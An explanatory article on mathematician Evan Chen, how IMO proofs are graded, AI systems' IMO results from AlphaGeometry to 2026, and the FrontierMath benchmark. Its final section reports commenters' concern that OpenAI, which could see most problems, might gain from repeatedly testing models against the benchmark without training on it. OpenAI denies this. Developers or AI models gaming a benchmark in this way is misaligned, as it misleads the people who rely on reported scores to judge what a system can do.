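# Evan Chen on FrontierMath and how well AI does mathematics

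## Evan Chen's work and how olympiad proofs are graded

Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, is a coach, problem writer and grader for math olympiads, contests in which school students answer problems with written proofs. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AI companies now use olympiad problems to show what their systems can do, and Chen has judged several of these efforts, in roles including outside evaluator and co-author of the FrontierMath benchmark. Chen has published little about AI, and opened a short comment on it in July 2025 with "I am not an AI expert".

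Chen won an IMO gold medal for Taiwan in 2014, scoring 36 out of 42, and was a winner of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) the same year, as Chen records in *Math Contest Photos and History*. From 2017 to 2024 Chen helped select and coach the US team and edited the USAMO, the national proof contest. Chen runs OTIS (Olympiad Training for Individual Study), which the *OTIS Syllabus* (Chen, 2025) describes as guided self-study using units of example problems and practice. Its latest class had about 800 students. Chen defended a doctoral thesis at MIT in December 2024 and taught the following summer as assistant director of MOP, the US team's three-week training camp.

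Chen's newest job is at Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for proving theorems. *What I'm up to now* (Chen, 2026), last updated on 15 June 2026, lists work there as a "math consultant" but gives no starting date. Earlier, on 5 February 2026, Chen joked on the microblog *because adulthood is lonely* (Chen, 2026) that the name of the company's system, AxiomProver, "seems like kind of an oxymoron". (An axiom is a statement accepted without proof.) The joke does not establish that Chen worked for Axiom by then.

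### The IMO and its medals

Each country may send up to six students to the IMO. They take a four-and-a-half-hour exam with three problems on each of two consecutive days, and they may bring only writing and drawing instruments. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), each solution earns a whole number of points from zero to seven, so a perfect score is 42.

The Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair, sets the medal cutoffs after the marking. No more than half the contestants may win a medal unless two thirds of the Jury agree to exceed that share, and the ratio of golds to silvers to bronzes must be roughly 1:2:3. The score needed for gold therefore varies from year to year. In 2026 it was 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and one British contestant reached it with four complete solutions and a single point on a fifth problem.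 In 2025 it was 35 points, so five complete solutions were "just enough", according to *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI.

The 2025 cutoff also shows how coarse the procedure can be. Chen counted 45 contestants tied on exactly 35 points that year. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, gives 72 golds among 321 medals. Giving gold to one sixth of the medalists would have meant 53 or 54 golds, but because of the tie, the Jury had to choose between 72 and 27. Since 2015 the Jury has made such choices from charts of medal numbers without seeing the corresponding scores, to prevent leaders from voting for their own students. It awarded medals to more than half of the contestants every year from 2023 to 2026. When a company announces that its system scored "gold", it is comparing the system's marks with a cutoff that depends on how that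 year's contestants scored.

### Coordination

The IMO sets marks through a process it calls coordination. Chen coordinated for virtual IMOs during the pandemic and in person in 2024 and 2025, and as of June 2026 planned to do so again that summer.

Grading starts before the contest, when a Chief Coordinator directs the writing of a marking scheme for each problem. The scheme sets out what partial progress is worth, and the Jury approves it. After the contest, two groups read each script separately: the student's own team leader and deputy, and the coordinators whom the host has assigned to that problem. The leader and deputy then meet with the coordinators, normally two of them, and both sides sign for the score if they agree. If they disagree, the dispute goes first to the Problem Captain, who heads the coordinators for that problem, then to the Chief Coordinator, and finally to the whole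 Jury, which considers the Chief Coordinator's recommendation and decides. For students from the host country, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem replace the coordinators.

Leaders make the best honest case for their students and translate scripts where necessary, while coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard. In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), vEnhance repeats the running joke that this is an "organized fight" between defence attorneys and prosecutors, but says it is much friendlier in practice.

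### A worked example: Turbo the snail

At the 2024 IMO, Chen coordinated Problem 5, in which a snail named Turbo has to cross a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. Turbo moves one cell at a time, sideways, up or down. If Turbo meets a monster, it goes back to the top row and starts a new attempt, remembering every cell it has visited. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees Turbo can reach the bottom row, wherever the monsters are.

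The answer is three attempts, and the size of the grid hardly matters. Two attempts cannot be enough, because the first cell Turbo enters in the second row may hold a monster, and so may the first cell Turbo enters in the third row on the next attempt. *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024) gives a strategy that works in three. Turbo spends the first attempt walking along the second row until reaching the monster there, and the rest of the strategy depends on where it was.

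Suppose first that the monster was not at either end of the row. Turbo can go down past it on the left or the right, then move underneath it into its column, which holds no other monster. Either route could meet a monster only in the third row, which has just one, so at least one route is safe.

If the monster was in a corner, say at the far left, Turbo can pass it on only one side. On the second attempt, Turbo descends a diagonal staircase away from that corner. If the staircase is clear, Turbo wins. If a second monster blocks it, Turbo can take a known safe path down to the left of that monster, step into its row, walk back along the row to the first monster's column and go straight down. This route is safe because each row and column has at most one monster, and Turbo has already found the ones in that row and column.

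Coordinators have to write the marking scheme before they see any scripts, which Chen calls one of the hardest parts of the job. For this problem, they reduced the guesswork by solving it themselves and then working out what any successful strategy has to look like. They marked off a region they called the "happy triangle": the whole first row, the middle 2021 cells of the second row, the middle 2019 of the third, and so on down to a single cell in row 1012. If Turbo meets the first monster inside this triangle, with safe paths to the cells diagonally above it on both sides, the left-or-right trick is enough. If Turbo meets it on leaving the triangle, Chen proves in his notes that the second attempt must trace the staircase. The monsters may form a diagonal wall with one gap, and Turbo may miss the gap by skipping any step of the staircase. Chen says in the notes only that "as far as we know"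 all working strategies are variations on this one, but that was enough to plan the marking around.

The scheme had items labelled A to K, but only two mattered for almost all scripts, each worth one point. Item G was for the idea that, in the easier case, a monster with two accessible "shoulders" can be passed on one side or the other. Item H was for the idea that, in the harder case, Turbo can find two monsters, even far apart, and then cut behind the one nearer the top. The coordinators had trouble wording these items to cover every possible solution and still be easy to read. They chose clumsy wording that left no gaps, and Chen then spent several meetings explaining it to team leaders with diagrams.

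Chen read scripts from about three in the afternoon until one in the morning and found that most deserved 0, 1 or 7. The full results agree. Bajnok, Berman and Treviño, in *Report on the 65th Annual International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), list 316 contestants with 0, 97 with 1 and 154 with 7, out of 609. The other 42 scored from 2 to 6. The mean score was 2.246, but only three contestants scored 2. Chen attributes the ease of marking to the nature of the problem, and the classification suggests why. A student who sees only the left-or-right trick has item G and nothing more. The next thing to find is the staircase, and after that little remains to prove.

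Marking does not always go so smoothly. In 2025 Chen worked on Problem 3, about functions on the positive integers, under a marking scheme that Chen describes as harsh. The coordinators had argued at length over how to treat one deduction that, as far as Chen recalls, no student made. They had not planned for some mistakes that students did make, such as a construction that was right except for one value of the function. Other marking is more generous. On Problem 2 of the 2017 IMO, which Chen attended as an observer with the US team, many students got four or five points for work that Chen thought had barely begun to solve the problem. A student's total therefore depends on that year's marking schemes as well as on the mathematics.

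### The MOHS scale

That 2017 example comes from *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025), in which Chen rates the difficulty of every IMO problem since 2000. Ratings run from 0 to 60 in steps of five, though Chen treats 50 as the practical maximum. A problem rated 5 is the easiest that belongs at an IMO. One rated 25 fits comfortably as the middle problem of a day's paper, and 35, Turbo's rating, is the highest suitable for that position. Usually only a handful of students solve a problem rated 45, and fewer than about five solve one rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Ratings of 55 and 60 are for problems unsuited to a timed exam, often because the solution is too long.

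The ratings are one person's opinion and don't always follow the results. In 2024 slightly fewer students solved Problem 6 than Problem 3 (five against eight), and its mean score was slightly lower, yet Chen rates Problem 3 harder, at 45 against 40. Chen distrusts raw scores because students get problems in sets of three, so a hard second problem leaves less time for the third, because a problem's position can discourage students from trying it, and because partial credit differs from year to year. The ratings are meant for a well-trained student who knows the standard theorems, and they count fiddly details as difficulty even when the main idea is easy.

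In the document, Chen calls the ratings "a whole lot of nonsense" and tells readers not to take them seriously. In *MOHS was a mistake* (2024), Chen complains of having started an endless argument among students about whether some problem is a 10 or a 30, and advises anyone who no longer needs help choosing practice problems to stop using the scale.

AI researchers used Chen's difficulty ratings anyway. Epoch AI relied on them to argue that the 2025 IMO had been a poor test of AI, and called them "as close to an authoritative expert opinion as we can get". The ratings seem a fair measure of what trained teenagers find hard, but it is less clear that they measure what machines find hard. No publicly available model in one evaluation solved the 2025 problem with the lowest rating, a 5, while a model did solve the problem rated 25.

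### Answers, proofs and formal proofs

How Turbo's problem is marked depends on what the solver has to hand in. In a short-answer version, the solver gives only the number, and a computer can mark it by comparing it with 3. This takes almost no effort and no judgment, but a lucky guess scores as well as a complete argument.

The IMO asks for proofs in ordinary language, so it needs coordinators to decide whether a gap in a student's argument is a harmless omission or the main difficulty of the problem. No program can settle that mechanically. A language model can grade such a proof, but its grade is also a judgment and can be wrong, just as a human grader's can.

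A formal proof can be checked without human judgment. The author writes the definitions, the claim and the argument in a programming language such as Lean, and a program checks whether each step follows from the ones before. The program accepts or rejects the whole proof, with no partial credit. People still have to make sure that the claim in Lean is the one they meant. For the Turbo problem, somebody would have to define what counts as a strategy and what the snail remembers between attempts. A mistake there could lead to a valid proof of a different statement. Turning ordinary proofs into checkable ones, known as "autoformalization", is also hard to automate. TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025), an interview with the founder of Axiom Math, lists it among the core difficulties, along with the shortage of formal mathematics to learn from compared with ordinary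 computer code.

Chen prefers this last kind of work. In a footnote on the June 2026 page that mentions Axiom, Chen professes to be "most interested in formalization" as a practical way to verify and digitize proofs, and contrasts it with feeding contest problems to language models for "medal-bragging on Twitter".

A contest that Chen runs has nonetheless become a short-answer test for those models. The OTIS Mock AIME imitates the American Invitational Mathematics Exam, with 15 problems to solve in three hours and whole-number answers from 0 to 999. OTIS students write the problems, and Chen writes in *The OTIS Mock AIME* that the contest is usually harder than the real exam by two to four problems. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* is a benchmark of 45 of these problems, from one paper in 2024 and two in 2025. Epoch AI rates them harder than the hardest level of MATH, an older benchmark,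 and easier than FrontierMath. The model being tested receives each problem as text, with drawing code replacing the picture in the three problems that have one. A second model checks its final answer against the key.

Nobody grades the reasoning, so errors can go unnoticed. This happened on a later edition of the exam that is not part of the benchmark. In December 2025, Chen discovered that the numbers in Problem 13 described a quadrilateral that could not exist. Many students had submitted the intended answer anyway, and Chen gave them the point.

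## AI at the olympiad, from AlphaGeometry to perfect scores

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, was the first AI system to come close to the standard of IMO gold medallists, though it could do only geometry. It combines a deduction engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry, with a small language model that suggests what to add to the diagram.

### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

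*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces AlphaGeometry with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The deduction engine starts from the given facts and keeps adding whatever its rules allow, until it reaches the goal or has nothing left to add. In this example it gets stuck, so the language model proposes an auxiliary construction, a point that the problem doesn't mention. The point is D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have AB = AC, BD = DC and the side AD in common, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

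Harder problems take several rounds of this. The system keeps up to 512 candidate sequences of constructions at once and runs for at most 16 rounds. Its proof of Problem 3 from the 2015 IMO uses three auxiliary points.

Much of the engine's work is chasing angles and lengths, which it treats as linear algebra. The equation ∠ABC = ∠XYZ becomes s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ), where s(AB) is the angle between the line AB and a fixed direction, ignoring multiples of 180°. With enough such equations, the engine can solve the system and find equalities that were not given.

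The language model has to learn which point is worth adding, but very few human geometry proofs exist in a form a computer can read, so the team generated its own. A program produced nearly a billion random sets of premises, and the engine deduced everything it could from each. For each fact the engine deduced, the program traced the deductions backwards to find the premises needed to prove it.

Suppose a random diagram contains our triangle ABC and the midpoint D. The engine deduces that the angles at B and C are equal, and the traceback shows that this depended on AB = AC and on D. Since D isn't needed to state the theorem, the program moves it from the premises into the proof. This gives the language model an example of a proof that starts by adding a midpoint. After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million included auxiliary constructions.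 The theorems included none of the problems later used for testing.

### "Verifiable and clean"

The test consisted of 30 IMO geometry problems set between 2000 and 2022, of which AlphaGeometry solved 25. The best earlier program, based on an algebraic technique called Wu's method, had solved 10, and the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. The medallists' figure is approximate because it counts a student's 4 points out of 7 as 0.57 of a problem, while AlphaGeometry received either full credit or none. The test also left out the quarter of eligible geometry problems that the system's specialised language could not express. Without the language model, the deduction engine solved 14.

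DeepMind asked Chen to look at AlphaGeometry's proofs. Trinh and Luong, in *AlphaGeometry* (2024), say that Chen evaluated "a selection" of them and found the output impressive "because it's both verifiable and clean". Earlier AI solutions to proof problems had been hit-or-miss and needed a person to check them. Chen could also imagine a program that solved geometry problems with pages of coordinate algebra, and was pleased that AlphaGeometry used angles and similar triangles "just as students do". Trinh, Wu and colleagues separately report that a coach of the US team, who had written books on olympiad geometry, recommended full marks for its solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems. They don't name the coach, but the description fits Chen.

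Chen's opinion is good evidence that the proofs were readable by olympiad standards, though Trinh and colleagues concede that they are harder to follow than a human's because the system uses much more elementary tools. His opinion is weaker evidence that all the proofs were correct. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found a mistake in the proof of Problem 1 from 2020. Its ninth step assumes that three points lie on a line, which no earlier step proves. They suspect a programming error and credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems. The machine-checkable structure that Chen praised made the mistake easy to locate, but the system's own checks had missed it.

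Chen's remark also leaves open how much the language model contributed, and later work makes this look less clear than the original comparison did. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested Wu's method again in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. The method turns a problem's premises and conclusion into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates, then checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. It solved 15 problems, up from 10 in the original comparison, and 14 of those took less than five seconds on a laptop. Adding AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, but no language model, brought the total to 21. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15, so it and Wu's method together solved 27. Wu's method is the coordinate-grinding approach that Chen was glad not to see. It can settle whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't produce a proof that a student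 could learn from.

Duan and colleagues went further and replaced the language model with a program that added auxiliary points at random. It solved 25 of the 30 problems, and 28 with some rules of thumb, such as preferring points where three lines meet. Their deduction engine was about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and could handle some arguments that AlphaGeometry's could not, so the results don't fairly compare the language model with random guessing. They do suggest that a fast engine and thousands of attempts can solve many of these particular problems, most of which Duan and colleagues consider relatively easy.

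DeepMind's next version, AlphaGeometry2, improved both parts. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original system. Both percentages count a problem as a failure if the system's language could not express it. Part of the gain came from a richer language, which covered 88% of the problems instead of 66%, and part from a language model trained on more data. The new engine can also work with two names for the same point. For instance, to show that the point X where two lines cross lies on a circle, it can define X′ as the point where the first line meets the circle, prove that X′ is also on the second line, and conclude that X and X′ are the same.

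### AlphaProof in 2024

Geometry normally supplies only two of the six problems at an IMO. For the 2024 contest, DeepMind paired AlphaGeometry2 with AlphaProof, which works in Lean and can attempt the other subjects. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof was trained. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and every proof or disproof that Lean accepted was used to train it for harder problems. Training continued during the contest, on variations of the contest problems that the system generated.

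Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry2 solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, the last of which only five students solved. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the IMO's rules.

The working conditions were very different from the students'. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and one solution took minutes but others took up to three days, while students get nine hours in total. When Eric Wieser, who helped develop AlphaProof, announced the result to other Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether anyone can claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem.

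The two remaining problems were both in combinatorics, and one was Problem 5, the Turbo problem that Chen had just coordinated. In the same discussion, a participant asked why a computer couldn't experiment with games until it found a winning strategy. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, answered that a simulation can suggest a strategy but proves nothing unless it covers everything the opponent might do, which for Turbo means every arrangement of the monsters. Another participant pointed out that people also find combinatorics hard to write in Lean.

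AlphaProof's solutions were verifiable but messy. Floris van Doorn, another mathematician in the discussion, noticed that the proof of Problem 2 starts with an induction on the number 12, with all the substantive argument in the base case and a trivial induction step. Lean accepts the proof because the logic is sound.

DeepMind also tried a third system that year, built on its Gemini language model, that read the problems and wrote its solutions in ordinary language. DeepMind thanked Chen and ten other people for helping to evaluate it, but published no score and said only that the results "showed great promise". Chen does not seem to have commented publicly on AlphaProof or this system at the time.

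### The gold medals of 2025

A year later, in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model working in ordinary language had solved Problems 1 to 5 of that year's IMO, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, its model worked under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. Former IMO medallists graded its proofs, while the IMO itself certified DeepMind's, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records. The IMO's president, quoted by Google DeepMind (2025), said the graders found most of DeepMind's solutions easy to follow. The organisers could not confirm how much computing power either company had used or whether people had helped, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

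Chen, who had coordinated Problem 3 that month, posted a few paragraphs about the results on 29 July under the name vEnhance. The post is Chen's fullest public statement on AI at the olympiad. Chen was "generally impressed" by how far language models had come since 2024 and congratulated the researchers, but thought comparing computers with human medallists was "more distracting than helpful", because medals matter mainly to people who cannot follow the problems. Chen thought readers of the blog would do better to try the problems themselves.

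Chen argued that the first five problems were "surprisingly accessible". Forty-five contestants tied at 35 points, and Chen pointed out that those ranked from 9th to 90th had all essentially solved five problems. Problem 3 was too easy for its place on the paper. Chen started on it at five in the morning while preparing to coordinate and had a full written solution by six, but normally feels lucky to solve a problem in that position within four and a half hours. It was also the only problem that any publicly available model solved consistently in tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new contest problems. Problem 6 was "brutal", and so much harder than the other five that the contest could not show how models would do on problems of intermediate difficulty.

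Epoch AI reached much the same conclusion nine days later. On Chen's MOHS scale, the six problems rate 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. DeepMind had already reported in May that a Gemini model solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Solving five problems rated 25 or lower was therefore little evidence of whether the newest models could do harder mathematics than their predecessors.

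This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the ratings are Chen's own. But Epoch AI also read the problems and the AI solutions, and that part of its argument doesn't depend on the ratings. Problem 1 asks about covering a triangular array of points with lines. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, remove it, and be left with a smaller version of the same problem. Both companies' models reached this smaller problem too, but they used paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution handles in a sentence. On Problem 3, the models took the same straightforward approach as people do.

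Still, 2025 was arguably a larger advance than the difficulty of the problems suggests. AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems into Lean and a program to confirm each proof. The 2025 models read the original problems and wrote proofs that no program could check, and OpenAI said that its model was not built specially for the IMO. A member of OpenAI's team told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models had been good mostly at tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Epoch AI accepts this point and sees progress in reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

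Chen's short comment fits this reading, though it doesn't develop the argument. It praises language models in particular and adds in parentheses that AlphaProof's result was based on Lean. Formal methods still scored as well. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved the same five problems with computer-checked proofs, according to *Aristotle* (2025), after people had translated the statements. But a general model could now do as well without the translation.

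### Problem 6

The problem that none of them solved is easy to state. The goal is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid, without overlapping, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

Only six contestants solved the problem. The minimum is 2112 tiles, while the obvious idea of leaving the diagonal uncovered takes 2 × 2024 = 4048. Because 2025 is 45², the uncovered squares can be staggered so that 44² = 1936 large square tiles fit between them, with 4 × 44 = 176 rectangles filling in around the edge. A solver then has to prove that no arrangement does better. *Vibe Reasoning*, a paper about this problem, connects that proof with the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, which guarantees that any long enough list of different numbers contains a long increasing or decreasing subsequence.

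Chen wrote that, as far as Chen knew, even finding the construction was "still out of reach of existing models", and that it remained to be seen how long this would last. Epoch AI's evidence supports the claim about existing models. MathArena gave a point for a construction with the right number of tiles, and no system earned it.

There seems to be no well-documented date for the first unaided AI solution to Problem 6. *Vibe Reasoning* (2025), a December case study on getting a solution out of frontier models, says that all AI systems had publicly failed to score on it. In May 2026, *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) presented a model that matched the previous year's 35 points, again missing only Problem 6. A month later, *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, still listed it as unsolved by every model tested.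 Chen's description therefore still held for some capable models almost a year later, though these tests don't rule out that a stronger model had solved it by then.

### Perfect scores in 2026

At the next IMO, held in Shanghai in July 2026, two Chinese companies reported full marks, Huawei with its Celia system and Xiaohongshu (the social media company known in English as RedNote) with its dots-note-3.0 model. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned all human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's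 entry was the lightest of three related models and that the company promised to release it openly.

Nvidia's Nemotron system also entered officially but did less well. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that IMO graders gave it 30 points, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. That was enough for gold in 2026 but would have earned only silver in 2025. Chen's complaint about medals seems right here, since Nemotron's "gold" represents four solved problems, one fewer than OpenAI's in 2025.

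Other perfect scores were unofficial. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to Axiom Math's AxiomProver and to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and wrote on LinkedIn that all four scored 42. AFP doesn't report who marked the answers or how long the systems had, so AxiomProver's perfect score is less well supported than the two that IMO graders awarded. Chen was working for Axiom by then and had planned to coordinate at the same IMO, but appears to have made no public comment on any of the 2026 results.

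A more carefully described unofficial test also produced a perfect score. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers five models, each run in several "harnesses", the software that lets a model work on a problem over many steps. The grading was stricter than the IMO's, with a proof earning 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step was missing. A different AI model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems both in Anthropic's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, the harness the report presents. Problem 3 was the obstacle for the weaker models, which failed it in all 18 of their runs in these two kinds of harness.

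Some models scored much higher in one harness than in another. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, averaged 20.7 points in its maker's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, enough to pass the gold cutoff.

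## The FrontierMath benchmark and the dispute over OpenAI's access

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of them much harder than the IMO's, whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI released it on 8 November 2024, before any AI system had scored gold at the IMO. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) write in *FrontierMath* that more than 60 mathematicians worked on it, including professors, Fields medallists and writers of IMO questions. Timothy Gowers, who had marked AlphaProof's solutions that summer, looked at some of the hardest problems and had "no idea how to solve" them. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thought that in the near term solving them would take an expert in the right area, or perhaps a graduate student using AI and algebra software.

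Chen co-authored the benchmark's technical paper and wrote a short post about the benchmark, *FrontierMath* (vEnhance, 2024), two days after the launch. In the post, Chen stresses that its opinions are personal and not necessarily those of "any collaborators". Neither the post nor Epoch AI's launch page specifies whether Chen wrote problems, reviewed them or did something else, though Chen had seen enough to describe how the organisers rejected problems.

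### Why a short answer can be enough

According to Chen, people who write contest problems usually want three things. The problem should need a creative insight. It should take little work once the solver has that insight, because contestants have only pencil and paper. It should also be elementary, because contestants can't look anything up. FrontierMath keeps the first requirement and reverses the other two. Its problems may demand heavy computation and advanced theory, because an AI system can run programs and has absorbed a lot of mathematics in training.

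This reversal makes short answers workable. Many IMO problems have only a statement to prove, and when there is an answer, as in Turbo's problem, it is often easy to guess. Chen compares FrontierMath with the IOI, the programming counterpart of the IMO, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. In these, "write a proof" becomes "implement an algorithm in code". If a program can reach the answer only by exploiting the problem's structure, a correct answer is some evidence that the programmer found that structure.

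The approach fails if the answer is easy to guess. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted answers to be large numbers or complicated objects such as matrices, so that a solver would have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics. Reviewers checked each problem for shortcuts. From what Chen saw, the organisers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems that a solver might answer by "engineer's induction", which means working out a few cases and assuming the pattern continues.

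A model answers each problem by writing a short Python function that returns its answer. It can run other programs first, for up to 30 seconds at a time, and it gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, is research-level mathematics.

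### A sample problem

One of the five problems that Epoch AI made public at the launch concerns a sequence of whole numbers beginning 0, 1, 2, 3. Each later term depends on the four before it:

aₙ = 198130309625 aₙ₋₁ + 354973292077 aₙ₋₂ − 427761277677 aₙ₋₃ + 370639957 aₙ₋₄

The problem uses p-adic distance, under which two whole numbers are close if a high power of the prime p divides their difference. For p = 5, the numbers 1 and 626 are close because they differ by 625 = 5⁴. The task is to find the smallest prime p that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 and for which the function n ↦ aₙ extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers. Roughly, this means that terms of the sequence must be close whenever their positions are close enough.

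The first candidate, 11, is wrong, but it looks right because aₙ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 11, for every n. Continuity depends on all the powers of 11, not just the first, and the sequence fails the condition at higher powers. Someone relying on engineer's induction could easily answer 11 and get no credit.

A better method is to look at repeated differences: the gaps between successive terms, then the gaps between those gaps, and so on. A theorem of Kurt Mahler states that the function extends continuously exactly when higher and higher powers of p divide these differences at the start of the sequence. Now, a sequence whose fourth differences are all zero satisfies

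aₙ = 4aₙ₋₁ − 6aₙ₋₂ + 4aₙ₋₃ − aₙ₋₄

Suppose the four large coefficients leave the same remainders as 4, −6, 4 and −1 when divided by p. Then taking differences four times gives only multiples of p, taking them eight times gives only multiples of p², and so on, as Mahler's theorem requires. A longer argument shows that no other primes work for this sequence. The prime 11 fails because the first coefficient leaves a remainder of 6, not 4.

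The rest is computation. A program subtracts 4, −6, 4 and −1 from the corresponding coefficients and looks for a prime that divides all four results. The only such prime is 9811, which does leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7.

This problem fits Chen's description well. The idea is short and pretty, but it needs theory that school students don't learn and arithmetic too tedious for an exam. The problem also shows that the format cannot test whether a solver can prove the answer. A solver could guess the condition on the remainders, skip the argument that no other primes work, and still receive full credit for 9811.

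### The objection to numerical answers

Chen conceded that checkable answers are "not a perfect replacement" for proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much may be lost by using them instead. Its writer had chosen problems for contests with numerical answers and found that creative ones were surprisingly hard to make. In the AIME, for instance, the main idea is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly and quickly.

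The writer suspected that many FrontierMath problems were like this, because a model could do well on them and badly on proofs. OpenAI had reported that its small reasoning model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath using Python. But the writer, a former IMO silver medallist, found o3-mini worse at a Hungarian school contest than the writer had been in ninth grade. It repeatedly got wrong a problem about whether a grasshopper can land on every positive integer exactly once while making exactly one jump of each positive integer length. The model had also done almost as well on Tier 3 as on the benchmark overall, so its 32% score did not correspond to any human level of ability, such as a schoolchild's or a graduate student's.

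Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, replied that OpenAI's high-scoring run had given the model far more time to reason than public users could. Glazer had read the model's reasoning and found that it was fairly good at catching its own mistakes. The comparison with the Hungarian contest was therefore unfair to the model, but Glazer didn't answer the complaint about what the problems test.

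Some FrontierMath problems are easier than others to solve without the intended mathematics. Jaerviniemi, who wrote problems for the benchmark, quoted Chen's "ruthless" remark in defence of the benchmark and explained that one problem is hard to solve by simulation because the solver needs six correct digits rather than three. With random sampling, each extra digit takes about a hundred times as many trials, so three more digits take about a million times as many. But a contributor who commented on the LessWrong post recalled that the mathematician Daniel Litt had not fully taken in that problems had to be guess-proof.

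Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes later solutions by OpenAI's models to two problems by Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems. The solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts that Pantone had not intended. Another problem's author thought that models kept failing it because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. The author had needed to prove the corresponding step in research, and the truth was subtler than the assumption. In that case, checking the numerical answer was enough to reject solutions that lacked the proof.

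### OpenAI's funding and access

At the launch, Epoch AI tested six models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models could run Python and had plenty of thinking time, but none solved more than 2% of the problems. Six weeks later, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported that it scored 25%. Glazer was shocked and expected o3 to "crush the IMO".

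The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, objected that the mathematicians had no chance to decide whether to work for OpenAI. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules, such as not emailing each other about the problems, and many believed the questions would stay with Epoch AI.

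Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post, "We made a mistake". The contract had barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. It had told some contributors that an AI lab was paying, but had not done so systematically or named the lab. Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

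One contributor asked how anybody could check that OpenAI was keeping the agreement, even if it were in writing. Other commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If its researchers can run the test whenever they like, they can try many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

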